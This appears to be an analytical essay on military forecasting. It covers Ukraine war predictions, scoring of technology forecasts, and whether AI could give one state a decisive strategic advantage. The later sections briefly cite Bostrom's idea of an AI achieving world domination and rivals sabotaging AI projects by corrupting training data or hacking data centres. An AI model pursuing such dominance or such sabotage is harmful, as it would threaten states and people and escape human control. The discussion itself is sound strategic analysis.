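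A fair test would randomly assign drones with and without AI guidance within the same units and compare hits per launch in the same weather and under the same jamming. Jamming matters a lot because a drone that can finish its attack without its operator has little advantage over one whose radio link never fails. Armies could run this test fairly easily, but they have good reasons not to publish the results.

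Bronk's 2026 account of the air war gives some indirect evidence that numbers matter. He explains the fighting by how many drones factories build, how many missiles are left and how many hours a fighter can fly before it needs a major overhaul. Ukraine's F-16s have shot down well over 2,500 Russian drones, but Ukraine can't keep using them this way because it wears out the planes and uses up scarce missiles. Bronk explains a good deal of the air war without mentioning AI, but some of the weapons he describes may use it, so his silence doesn't show that AI is unimportant.

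### How quickly each side responded

Each side has found counters to many of the other's new weapons, but the time this took has varied from days to years.

| New threat | In use from | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian hack of Viasat | 24 February 2022 | Starlink satellite terminals | First terminals arrived after four days |
| Russian jamming and strikes on air defences | 24 February 2022 | Moving and scattering the batteries | Defences began recovering on the third day |
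| Russian propeller-driven attack drones | Autumn 2022 | Deep belts of guns, small missiles and interceptor drones | By summer 2026 these cheap defences made most of the interceptions |
| Russian glide bombs | Autumn 2023 | Western fighters | Still difficult to counter in summer 2026 |
| Ukrainian long-range drone waves | Several a week by summer 2026 | Moving air defences deeper into Russia | Most drones stopped, but less protection near the front |

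Ukraine responded fastest when it could rearrange equipment it already had or add something a foreign company was already selling. Glide bombs are harder to counter because the planes that drop them stay about 70 kilometres behind Russian lines, where the missiles on Ukraine's F-16s can't effectively reach them. Ukraine hopes to change this in early 2027 with Swedish Gripen fighters and a longer-range missile. By then Russia will have been using glide bombs on a large scale for more than three years.

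Each side has copied the other. Ukraine now drops American and French glide bombs, and both sides launch long-range drones by the hundred. Ukraine also builds interceptor drones to shoot down Russian drones. Bronk describes these interceptors as essentially cheap missiles with propellers.

Russia then added drones with jet engines. In December 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces were shooting down 80% of them, but he called the remaining 20% a "bloody awful situation" (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The number that get through also depends on how many Russia launches. If a defender's interception rate rises from 60% to 80%, half as many drones get through, but the attacker can cancel the improvement by launching twice as many. This is another reason it is hard to separate the effects of better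 technology from those of higher production.

A response can also create a new weakness. When Russia moved air defences away from the front to protect its oil facilities, more Ukrainian drones got through to Russian supply routes, and Ukrainian fighters had more chances to attack. Forecasters who consider one weapon and one countermeasure at a time would miss effects like this.

### How accurate are long-range forecasts of military technology?

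Two reviews from 2018 checked forecasts made around the 1990s about military technology in 2020. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 predictions from five sources, including a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated how far each prediction had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

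Predictions about information technology did better than those about physical weapons and vehicles, scoring 0.87 against 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. The usual explanation is that computing power has followed steady trends, which makes it easier to extrapolate.

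But 0.76 was a generous mark, because a prediction counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had built and tested the system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". They also did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which they admit is a serious gap. Under the stricter test of an earlier study, which required a technology to arrive close to the predicted year, only 14% of long-range forecasts succeeded.

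Above all, they scored whether a device existed and deliberately left out its effect on war, because that effect depends on whether a war happens and who fights it. Three of their five sources predicted in the 1990s that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets. That was an impressive prediction about technology, but it did not cover whose army would have the drones, how many it would have, or whether the other side would have them too.

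O'Hanlon, whose work was one of the five sources, also graded his own predictions. In 2000 he had predicted the progress of 29 technologies over the next 20 years. He expected revolutionary change in two (computer hardware and software), high change in eight and moderate change in the other 19. The categories describe a technology's performance. A moderate change improves it by at most a few tens of percent, while a revolutionary change lets the technology do important things on the battlefield that it couldn't attempt before.

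In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), O'Hanlon kept 19 of his 29 ratings and revised ten. He rightly concluded that events had generally borne out his cautious view, since most of the technologies improved only gradually. But he revised all eight of his "high" ratings, seven of them downward. By his revised ratings, a forecaster who rated every technology "moderate" would have got 24 right, five more than O'Hanlon did, but would have missed the three revolutionary changes, which were in computers and robotics. Counting correct answers is therefore a poor way to judge such forecasts, because a few technologies can matter more than all the rest.

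O'Hanlon gave two reasons for having underrated robotics. He had looked at technologies one by one, but drones improved because computers, sensors and other parts became small and cheap together. He had also not foreseen how eagerly armed forces would adopt drones once they were fighting wars in which drones could save soldiers' lives. Both reasons apply to AI, which armies will combine with other technology and adopt at different speeds.

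Forecasts of what technology will do to an enemy have a worse reputation than forecasts about devices. Defense News' *putting the digital revolution in context* (2021) describes how enthusiasts who had watched American weapons defeat Iraq in 1991 predicted that NATO air power would easily intimidate Serbian militias in Kosovo in 1999. It attributes that error partly to "breathless expectations about military technology" and partly to misreading the region's politics. This is one example that a critic picked, and nobody seems to have scored such forecasts as systematically as Kott and Perconti scored forecasts about devices. Scoring them would require predictions such as "drones will cause more than half of casualties in the next large war between states", each with a probability and a rule for who does the counting.

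O'Hanlon also suggested in 2018 that armies' new vulnerability to cyber attack might be the most consequential development since 2000, and that drones were important but still confined to niche areas. He added that nobody could be sure about cyber attack without a war between comparable opponents. The war in Ukraine has been the closest to such a war, and drones have mattered far more in it than hacking.

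## Forecasts of later phases of the war and of other wars

Some forecasters kept overrating Russia after it failed to take Kyiv, but by 2023 several prominent forecasts had overrated Ukraine instead. That shift would be unexpected if forecasters usually overrate the stronger army.

### Ukraine's advances in autumn 2022

On 27 June 2022, when Russia was gaining ground in the Donbas, Andrew Milburn published "Time Is Not on Kyiv's Side". The article is included in the Modern War Institute's *The Ukraine Papers* (2025), a collection of analyses of the war, each marked with its date. Within five months Ukraine had driven Russian troops out of most of the Kharkiv region and retaken the city of Kherson. The title was a poor forecast of that autumn's fighting, but because it gave no date, anyone who still expects Russia to win a war of attrition could call it right.

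The amount of land Ukraine regained in 2022 is uncertain. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) puts it at roughly 75,000 square kilometres by November, out of about 115,000 that Russia had seized, which would have left Russia with 40,000. But CSIS also says that Russia now holds 75,000 square kilometres taken since the invasion, and Russia has advanced far too slowly since 2022 to have gained the other 35,000. The Institute for the Study of War's percentages imply a net Ukrainian gain of about 14,000 square kilometres between the end of April and the end of 2022, which is still more than Russia's net gain over the next three years.

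Forecasts about Ukraine's allies also overrated Russia. Europe had bought about 40% of its natural gas from Russia, and many people expected European support to splinter, especially once Russia cut off most of that supply. European countries reduced their energy use by 15% and found other suppliers. Langfitt reports in *Why most predictions about the Ukraine war have been proved wrong* that a year into the war a strong majority of Europeans still favoured arming Ukraine. A mild winter helped, so the pessimistic forecasts might have been more accurate in a cold one.

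Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, had been more optimistic about Ukraine than most analysts before the invasion, and the autumn advances seemed to prove him right. In September 2022 he hoped that Ukraine would restore the pre-invasion front line by the end of the year and be in Crimea by the middle of 2023 (The Kyiv Independent, *Retired US general*, 2022). On 2 January 2023 he wrote that Ukraine "will liberate Crimea by end of August" if its allies delivered what they had promised and kept up sanctions (LB.ua, 2023), but Russia still holds Crimea.

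Hodges's January forecast was conditional, and he could fairly say that the allies did not meet the condition. According to RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine’s Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, the allies took four months too long to decide what to send, and only part of it arrived in time for the 2023 offensive. But he gave the September dates without any such condition, at least as the newspaper reported them. His faith in Ukraine made him more accurate than most people in February 2022, but less accurate a year later.

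RUSI's *War in Ukraine* took a similar view, describing a "viable path" to Russia's defeat "within the next year". Russia has not been defeated since the invasion, but a viable path is only a possibility, so the claim cannot be scored as right or wrong.

### The 2023 counteroffensive

In June 2023 Ukraine attacked in the south, hoping to reach the Sea of Azov and cut Russia's land route to Crimea. American, British and Ukrainian officers had prepared with eight major tabletop wargames. These suggested that Ukraine could reach the sea in 60 to 90 days in the best case, according to *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted by New Kontinent.

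Ukraine planned to advance nearly nine miles (about 14 kilometres) to the village of Robotyne in the first 24 hours of its counteroffensive, according to the Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls*. Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine’s counteroffensive failed* (2023) puts the actual advance at 20 kilometres in 100 days, only about 40% farther than the goal for the first day.

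US intelligence forecasts were much more accurate. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that a top secret assessment from early February 2023, leaked in April, predicted Ukraine would make "modest territorial gains" because it would struggle to gather enough troops, ammunition and equipment. The National Intelligence Council thought Ukraine was unlikely to retake as much land as it had the previous autumn. These forecasts were right, although the Hoover Institution's *Documents Stamped “Top Secret” Are Not Always Accurate* (2023) treated them as the most speculative part of the leak.

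The failed forecast about Kyiv gave people a reason to ignore the pessimistic US assessment of Ukraine's counteroffensive. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine unhappy about US pessimistic assessment of counteroffensive success* (2023) quotes someone in contact with senior Ukrainian officials as saying that the assessment came from "the same people who said that Kyiv would fall in three days". The earlier error was a reasonable ground for doubt, but it didn't rebut the agencies' specific point about troops and ammunition.

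The agencies' other forecasts are less informative. They also gave the offensive a 50-50 chance of success, which seems more optimistic than the February assessment, unless "success" meant something short of reaching the sea. In August they forecast that Ukraine would not reach the city of Melitopol that year, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Three lines of defence* (2023). That was correct, but by then the offensive had been struggling for two months.

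According to RUSI's report, Ukraine's original plan was for twelve armoured and mechanised brigades to break through on 30 kilometres of front, isolate Tokmak within seven days and push on toward Melitopol. If they moved fast enough, they would have to beat only six Russian regiments. RUSI considers this plan sound, but Ukraine never carried it out. The brigades were short of equipment and training, and Ukraine split its forces among several lines of attack. Its planners hoped the shock would make Russian troops break, as they had near Kharkiv in 2022. But the Russians held, and their army could use all 105,000 of its troops in the area.

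Planners may have been too optimistic about this offensive simply because it was their own, although taking one Russian collapse as a sign of the next looks like a clear case of correcting too far. Russia's planners had made much the same mistake at Kyiv without any such lesson behind them, when they set a timetable of days and counted on the defenders to give up. The split in Washington also fits the idea that people who plan an attack are too optimistic about it. The US military, which had helped design the offensive, was confident in it, while the intelligence agencies gave it even odds.

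Cohen and O'Brien argue that people corrected too little after the bad forecasts of 2022, and so remained pessimistic about Ukraine and reluctant to reinforce its successes. Some people may have corrected too little and others too much. Governments that still doubted Ukraine may have been slow to send equipment, while planners overrated what Ukraine could do with what it got.

The intelligence agencies may not have corrected their 2022 error at all. They were pessimistic about Ukraine in both February 2022 and 2023, so being right the second time doesn't show that they had become better at judging armies.

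### Missiles, money and revolution

Another common prediction in 2022 was that Russia would soon run out of missiles. In December 2026 it was still carrying out a long-range strike campaign, which *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2, 2026* (Noonan, 2026) describes as a danger even to foreign embassies.

It is easy to see how such a forecast goes wrong. If a country has a stock of *S* missiles, fires *u* a month and makes *m* a month, the stock lasts

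$$T = \frac{S}{u-m}$$

months. Take an invented stock of 1,000 missiles and a firing rate of 100 a month. With no production, it lasts ten months. If factories make 60 a month, it lasts 25 months, and if they make 100, it never runs out. Estimating the stock well is therefore not enough, because production can change. According to RUSI, Russia began moving to a war economy as early as May 2022.

Forecasts of Russia's political and economic collapse have longer deadlines. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that nearly half of 167 experts surveyed by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expected Russia to become a failed state or break up by 2033. The council's senior staff seem to have been less sure of Russia's weakness. Their list of the year's top risks and opportunities, in the council's *Global Foresight 2023* (2023), included Ukraine losing the war.

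Russia has not broken up, and in mid-2026 CSIS judged that its war economy was strained but had "not yet buckled". This is only weak evidence against the survey's pessimists. An expert who gave Russia a 60% chance of collapsing by the end of 2033, with the same risk every year, would have put the chance of a collapse in the first four years at only 28%.

In autumn 2022, many people hoped the war would end suddenly. In his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, Strachan recalls people hoping that Putin was fatally ill, or that Russia would respond to the war with a revolution, as it had in 1905 and 1917. He thinks people in any war tend to expect something to end it within six months or so, and move the date when nothing does.

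### The front in 2026

Forecasters still disagree about who is winning. Turchin used an attrition model and called Ukraine's defeat inevitable. CSIS used data on casualties and territory and found that Russia had lost the initiative, with a net loss of roughly 400 square kilometres in April and May 2026. Seth Jones, who co-wrote the CSIS report, had also co-written the November 2021 forecast that Russian forces would overrun Kyiv within hours.

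In October 2026 Putin claimed that Kyiv planned to hold the rest of the Donbas for a year and a half, and said that Russia would take it "much faster" than that. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reported at the start of December that Russia's autumn attempt to break through there had so far failed, and that Ukraine had pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres over several months. Putin's forecast could still prove right, but Russia's progress by December did not support it.

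Extending recent trends wouldn't have worked well this year either. From late December 2025 to early June 2026, Russian troops advanced toward Sloviansk at about 90 metres a day, according to CSIS, and they still had more than 20 kilometres to go. At that rate they would reach the city in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. But Meduza reports that by December, weeks of Ukrainian counterattacks had halted the Russians short of a smaller town nearby.

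### Kabul, Iraq and two older wars

On 11 August 2021 a US defence official, citing intelligence, told Reuters that the Taliban could take Kabul within 90 days. They took it four days later, so the forecast was technically correct. But an analyst who gave Kabul an even chance of falling within 90 days, with the same risk each day, would have put the chance of it falling in the first four days at 3%.

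The Afghan army was larger and better equipped on paper than the Taliban, so forecasters overrated the side with more soldiers and weapons, as they did at Kyiv.

In the 1991 Gulf War, analysts correctly expected the United States to beat Iraq but greatly overrated the losses that Iraq could inflict. Many thought that the long war with Iran had hardened the Iraqi army, much as analysts later thought that fighting in Syria had hardened Russia's. Some professional analysts estimated that well over 10,000 Americans would die. Cohen and O'Brien count 96 US deaths in action, while CSIS counts 383 deaths, probably because it includes accidents and illness. Even compared with the higher count, the estimate was at least 26 times too high.

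Iraq is one of three historical cases in an appendix to Cohen and O'Brien's study. Rutland, in The National Interest, describes all three as cases where the conventional wisdom about a coming war was wrong, but Cohen and O'Brien chose the two older cases as examples of more sober judgement.

In October 1903, before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, a New York Times editorial judged Japan stronger at sea. That December, a military correspondent of The Times of London thought the two fleets evenly matched and expected seamanship and tactics to decide the war. Japan destroyed almost the entire Russian fleet in 1905. The Times of London took a much harsher view of the Russian navy from March 1904, but the war had started by then, so the paper was partly reacting to Russian failures.

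The other is Italy's entry into the Second World War in 1940. Herbert Matthews of the New York Times thought Italy had a "powerful weight to throw into the balance". But in May 1939 he had warned that a long war would turn against Italy and Germany because their economies were weaker than those of Britain and France. German military attachés in Italy were more sceptical of its forces than Hitler was. In August 1939 the Italian army staged a large exercise to impress the foreign press, then ended it a day early without explanation. Italy's later defeats in Greece and North Africa suggest that Matthews rated its forces too highly, though he was right about its economic weakness.

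### Do forecasters overrate the stronger side?

| Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error | Was the overrated side stronger on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903: Russian and Japanese fleets evenly matched | Japan destroyed the Russian fleet | Overrated Russia | About equal |
| 1939–40: Italy a major player, but with a weak economy | Defeats in Greece and North Africa | Overrated Italy somewhat | Depends on which allies count |
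| 1990–91: over 10,000 US dead in Iraq | 96 killed in action | Overrated Iraq | No |
| August 2021: Kabul could fall within 90 days | Fell in four days | Overrated the Afghan government | Yes |
| February 2022: Kyiv falls in three or four days | Kyiv held | Overrated Russia | Yes |
| June 2022: time is not on Kyiv's side | Ukraine regained ground that autumn | Overrated Russia in the short run | Yes |
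| January 2023: Ukraine takes Crimea by the end of August | Russia kept it | Overrated Ukraine | No |
| January 2023: Russia fails or breaks up by 2033 | Not by December 2026 | Still open | – |
| February 2023: modest Ukrainian gains | About 20 km in 100 days | None | – |
| Spring 2023: Sea of Azov in 60–90 days at best | Ukraine did not reach it | Overrated Ukraine | No |

Since 1990, the forecasts in the table have overrated the side that was stronger on paper three times and the weaker side three times. But this count depends on which cases we include. Forecasters would seem to favour the stronger side if we left out Iraq and the 2023 offensive, and the weaker side if we added other hopeful predictions from early 2023. Six of the ten forecasts also come from a single war, and some of the forecasters were reacting to the same events.

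A bigger problem with collecting famous failures is that it can make well-calibrated forecasters look biased. Suppose forecasters give the stronger side an 80% chance of winning each of a hundred wars, and it wins eighty. They are perfectly calibrated, but a historian who studied only the twenty wars it lost would conclude that forecasters always overrate the stronger side. To test for a real tendency, we would also need studies of the wars that went as expected, and few people write those.

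### Biased or overconfident?

A *biased* forecaster tends to err in one direction, while an *overconfident* forecaster is too sure of the answer, so outcomes fall outside the stated range more often than they should. Suppose two analysts each predict how long ten cities will hold out, give or take five days. The first is biased, with every prediction twenty days too low. The second is twenty days too low for five cities and twenty days too high for the other five, so the errors average zero and the analyst is unbiased. Both are badly overconfident because none of their ranges includes the right answer.

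The two faults need different remedies. The first analyst should add twenty days to every forecast, while the second should give much wider ranges.

Correcting for the wrong bias after Kyiv could have made later forecasts much worse. On the first day of the invasion, the Metaculus crowd gave Kyiv a 90% chance of falling, or odds of 9:1. If an analyst had concluded that forecasters were biased toward Russia and divided the odds of Russian success by nine from then on, the Kyiv forecast would have dropped to a sensible 50%. But the same correction would have turned the intelligence agencies' 50-50 forecast for the 2023 offensive into a 90% chance of Ukrainian success. If success meant reaching the sea, which Ukraine did not do, the forecast's Brier score would have risen from 0.25 to 0.81, where higher is worse.

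An analyst who diagnosed overconfidence would have moved every forecast toward 50%, for instance by taking the square root of the odds. The 90% forecast for Kyiv would have become 75%, which is still too high but scores 0.56 instead of 0.81. The 50-50 forecast would have stayed the same.

The errors suggest overconfidence more than a general bias toward the stronger side, because they go both ways and many are large. The evidence is limited because few of these forecasters gave a range or a probability. Individual forecasters may also have their own biases. The dates Hodges got wrong, for example, all erred in Ukraine's favour.

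Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the January 2023 Foreign Affairs poll *Will Ukraine Wind Up Making Territorial Concessions to Russia?*, which asked 73 experts whether the war's most likely outcome was a negotiated settlement in which Kyiv gave up some territory. Of the 73, 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher.

A list of 72 of the answers, as Foreign Affairs (2023) published them, shows how little the experts agreed:

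| | Agree | Disagree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed experts | 23 | 40 | 9 |
| Confidence of seven or more | 14 | 26 | 4 |

Of the 44 confident experts, 40 took a side, with an average confidence of 7.85. If that means a 78.5% chance of being right, about 31 of the 40 should be right. But they split 26 to 14, so at most 26 can be. The experts therefore look overconfident whatever happens in the war.

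This isn't proof, because Foreign Affairs did not define its confidence scale as a probability, and even well-calibrated experts will sometimes split on a single question. Still, experts who know that many of their colleagues disagree have good reason to be less sure.

The poll is weaker evidence of bias, since many experts who disagreed were not predicting a Ukrainian victory. Dan Altman, for example, expected the war to end in a ceasefire, and Keith Darden thought Ukraine was unlikely to regain its 1991 borders by force. The historical record may also have supported them, since by CSIS's figures only 16% of wars between states since the Second World War have ended with a peace agreement. The war's outcome may not show who was right either, because the most likely outcome in January 2023 need not be the one that happens.

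At least one analyst of the war, Ivan Torres, who writes the newsletter Jomini of the West, is keeping the kind of long record needed to measure overconfidence. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), Torres put the probability that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength at 80–95%. Torres had listed four conditions beforehand that would lower this estimate and found that none had occurred, but also reported that one judgement from October had failed the test set for it. Out of twenty judgements at 80–95%, we should expect between one and four to be wrong. Many more than four would be a sign of overconfidence, whichever army the wrong judgements favoured.

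## The argument that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder achieve "complete world domination". He had in mind an AI system or the project that built it, but people now use the term for states too.

Ordinary military superiority falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it can't safely invade and has not been able to make the Kim government stop its nuclear programme. *Decisive strategic advantage*,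 an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction, because the dominant power may have to be safe from every present and future attack. A state that could ruin all its rivals but would lose its own cities doing so would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

### The argument and its authors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of the argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that *superintelligence*, AI far smarter than any human, would act as billions of automated scientists and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

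Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence was the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had no advantage in numbers, but it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

The Gulf War is a reason not to generalise too much from Kyiv, since forecasters in 1991 greatly underrated the side with better technology. The Pentagon's report on the war, which War on the Rocks calls exuberant, presented it as proof of a "military-technological revolution". But a paper from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, also credits the ground offensive, which used ideas about manoeuvre and armour from the 1970s and 1980s. The coalition had had years to learn to use its technology. It also faced an enemy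 without nuclear weapons, and its aim was limited to driving Iraq out of Kuwait, so it left Saddam Hussein in power.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries by non-nuclear means but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons either, so only this second kind would be a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear-armed rivals.

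*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, says that the scenario *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay both describe how rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. The argument also appears in military journals. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, says that the "Free World" must win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

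RAND's researchers are more cautious. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI "might" produce a decisive "wonder weapon", for example a cyber attack so complete that the victim could not retaliate in kind. The argument needs five premises:

1. One state gains a large lead in AI.
2. It turns the lead into weapons, plans and production.
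3. Its rivals cannot copy or counter these in time.
4. The lead defeats nuclear deterrence.
5. The leader uses its advantage, and the other side yields.

It is tempting to give each premise a probability and multiply, but that can badly understate the risk. Pruet and colleagues distinguish a world where AI improves gently as resources grow from one where it improves abruptly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the abrupt world has a 20% chance. In that world each premise is 80% likely once the earlier ones hold, and in the gentle world each is 20% likely. The chance that all five hold is then

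$$0.2 \times 0.8^5 + 0.8 \times 0.2^5 = 0.066$$

or 6.6%. Averaged over the two worlds, each premise is 32% likely, and multiplying five such averages gives 0.3%, about a twentieth of the right answer. Almost all of the risk comes from the abrupt world, where the premises tend to be true together. A sceptic who shows that each premise is doubtful on average has therefore shown less than it seems.

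### Could one state get far enough ahead?

A large lead is most plausible if AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would be roughly the labour of a million researchers. They note that even if progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Suppose one country starts this process *L* years before its rival, and its progress becomes *s* times as fast. When the rival starts, the leader is ahead by

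$$\text{Lead} = s \times L$$

years of progress at the old pace. With a tenfold speedup, a head start of six months becomes a lead of five years. A Gulf War lead of 20 years would take a head start of two years, or a 40-fold speedup with a head start of six months. Aschenbrenner's further claim that "mere months" could be decisive therefore needs either a much greater speedup or a shortcut to military power. These are also years of progress in AI, and weapons may not keep up.

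Many forecasters in 2022 measured Russia's lead by its total strength, though only part of its army could attack. Counting a country's chips could lead to the same mistake. Chips are still worth counting, because Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. But a country's chips may belong to many companies and already be in use. Pruet and colleagues suggest also measuring how long a government would need to redirect them to a national purpose, which is much like asking how many Russian troops could attack in the first week.

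The head start may also vanish. Aschenbrenner thought China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", or steal a finished model. A theft on the day the leader's system was ready would reduce *L* almost to zero, however large *s* was.

The best reply is that a lead can be large even if nobody measures it well. Pruet and colleagues observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so the first group to reach one important threshold may be the first to reach many. If that group's lead then grows fortyfold, an analyst could misjudge the lead's size by a factor of two and still be right about who is ahead.

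### From a better model to a stronger military

In 2022 forecasters assumed that Russia's hackers and aircraft would achieve roughly what they could on paper. Inferring an AI model's military effect from its test scores risks the same error.

Hacking is a good test case. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so good at hacking that it first gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguished two things an attacker needs to do, finding a flaw in a program and exploiting a known flaw, for instance by working out the exact input that makes the program run the attacker's code.

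Mythos was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill, into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos released in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

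Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Mythos probably improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and better ranking the flaws it finds, which saves people time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, is less guarded and reports significant advances in both skills.

None of this shows what Mythos could do to an army. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT. A seven-month lead is also far shorter than the 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War comparison.

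Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, explains that cyber attacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers could not confidently predict the results, were hindered by secrecy rules, and had too few experts. He argues that AI will mainly relieve the shortage of experts, and so make cyber attack a much more strategic weapon. That would have helped Russia, whose hackers could not keep up the pace of their first weeks. The Carnegie Endowment cites a Ukrainian government report that Russian hackers attacked military targets less often as the war went on, and turned to public services and energy. But more hackers would not make an attack's effects predictable, and generals can't safely plan an invasion around effects they can't predict.

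Armies also have to absorb whatever AI invents. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI depends less on the technology than on armies absorbing it. He compared an army that can't do this to a guest with a wired jaw at a feast. Fearon similarly argues that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Mitre told the senators that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than being first to invent it.

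The best reply to these doubts is that AI might do much of this work itself. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* says that AI now combines intelligence and recommends actions, cutting the time needed for decisions from days to minutes. The United States used AI to rank targets and plan strikes in its 2026 war with Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories too.

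If robots can do that, the side with the most factories may gain more than the side with the best AI model. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and several RAND colleagues, recommends that the US military use AI in ways that take advantage of mass. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes one of the report's examples, in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. The calculation relies on a combat model from the First World War and has the weaknesses of such models, but it suggests that a country with slightly worse AI and many more drones could hold its own.

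### Could rivals copy or counter it in time?

Ukraine began to recover from Russia's first attacks within days, and many forecasters had not accounted for its ability to adapt. A rival of the leading AI power would adapt too, and it could start before any war.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, predicts that rivals would stop any state that tried to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, although people often cite the paper for the danger of such an advantage. Rivals would sabotage the state's AI project. They could bribe or blackmail insiders, corrupt the training data, hack the data centres' cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and would not stop hackers or insiders. The paper calls the resulting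 standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Rivals might not sabotage the project in time, because they first have to notice it, understand how close it is to success and accept the risk of war. Pruet and colleagues point out that a country falling behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If the benefits arrive abruptly, it has a much stronger reason to attack but may also have little warning. They list as an open question whether AI will make major discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can hardly observe.

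Some counters also take years to develop, as Ukraine found with Russia's glide bombs, so a new weapon could decide a short war before the other side can counter it.

However, a state cannot use a secret lead to coerce its rivals, because they won't give in to a threat they don't know about. If it reveals what it can do, they gain time to hide their forces, copy the capability or sabotage it. It can deny them that time only by attacking without warning, and against a nuclear power such an attack has to work completely.

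### Nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Hendrycks and colleagues more cautiously list a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can't hide, among the things that might erode deterrence.

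Fearon gives a detailed case against this. Nuclear powers try to maintain a *secure second-strike force*, meaning enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack to retaliate with. They put them on submarines, trucks and aircraft, so the attacker has to find and destroy very different things at nearly the same moment. If there are *n* such targets and the attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is

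$$P(\text{none survives}) = p^n$$

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each target.

Russia's opening strikes missed most of Ukraine's mobile air defences, and its plan to seize Kyiv needed several steps to work the first time. A disarming nuclear strike would need far more to go right the first time, and Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse one realistically. The attacker therefore couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success.

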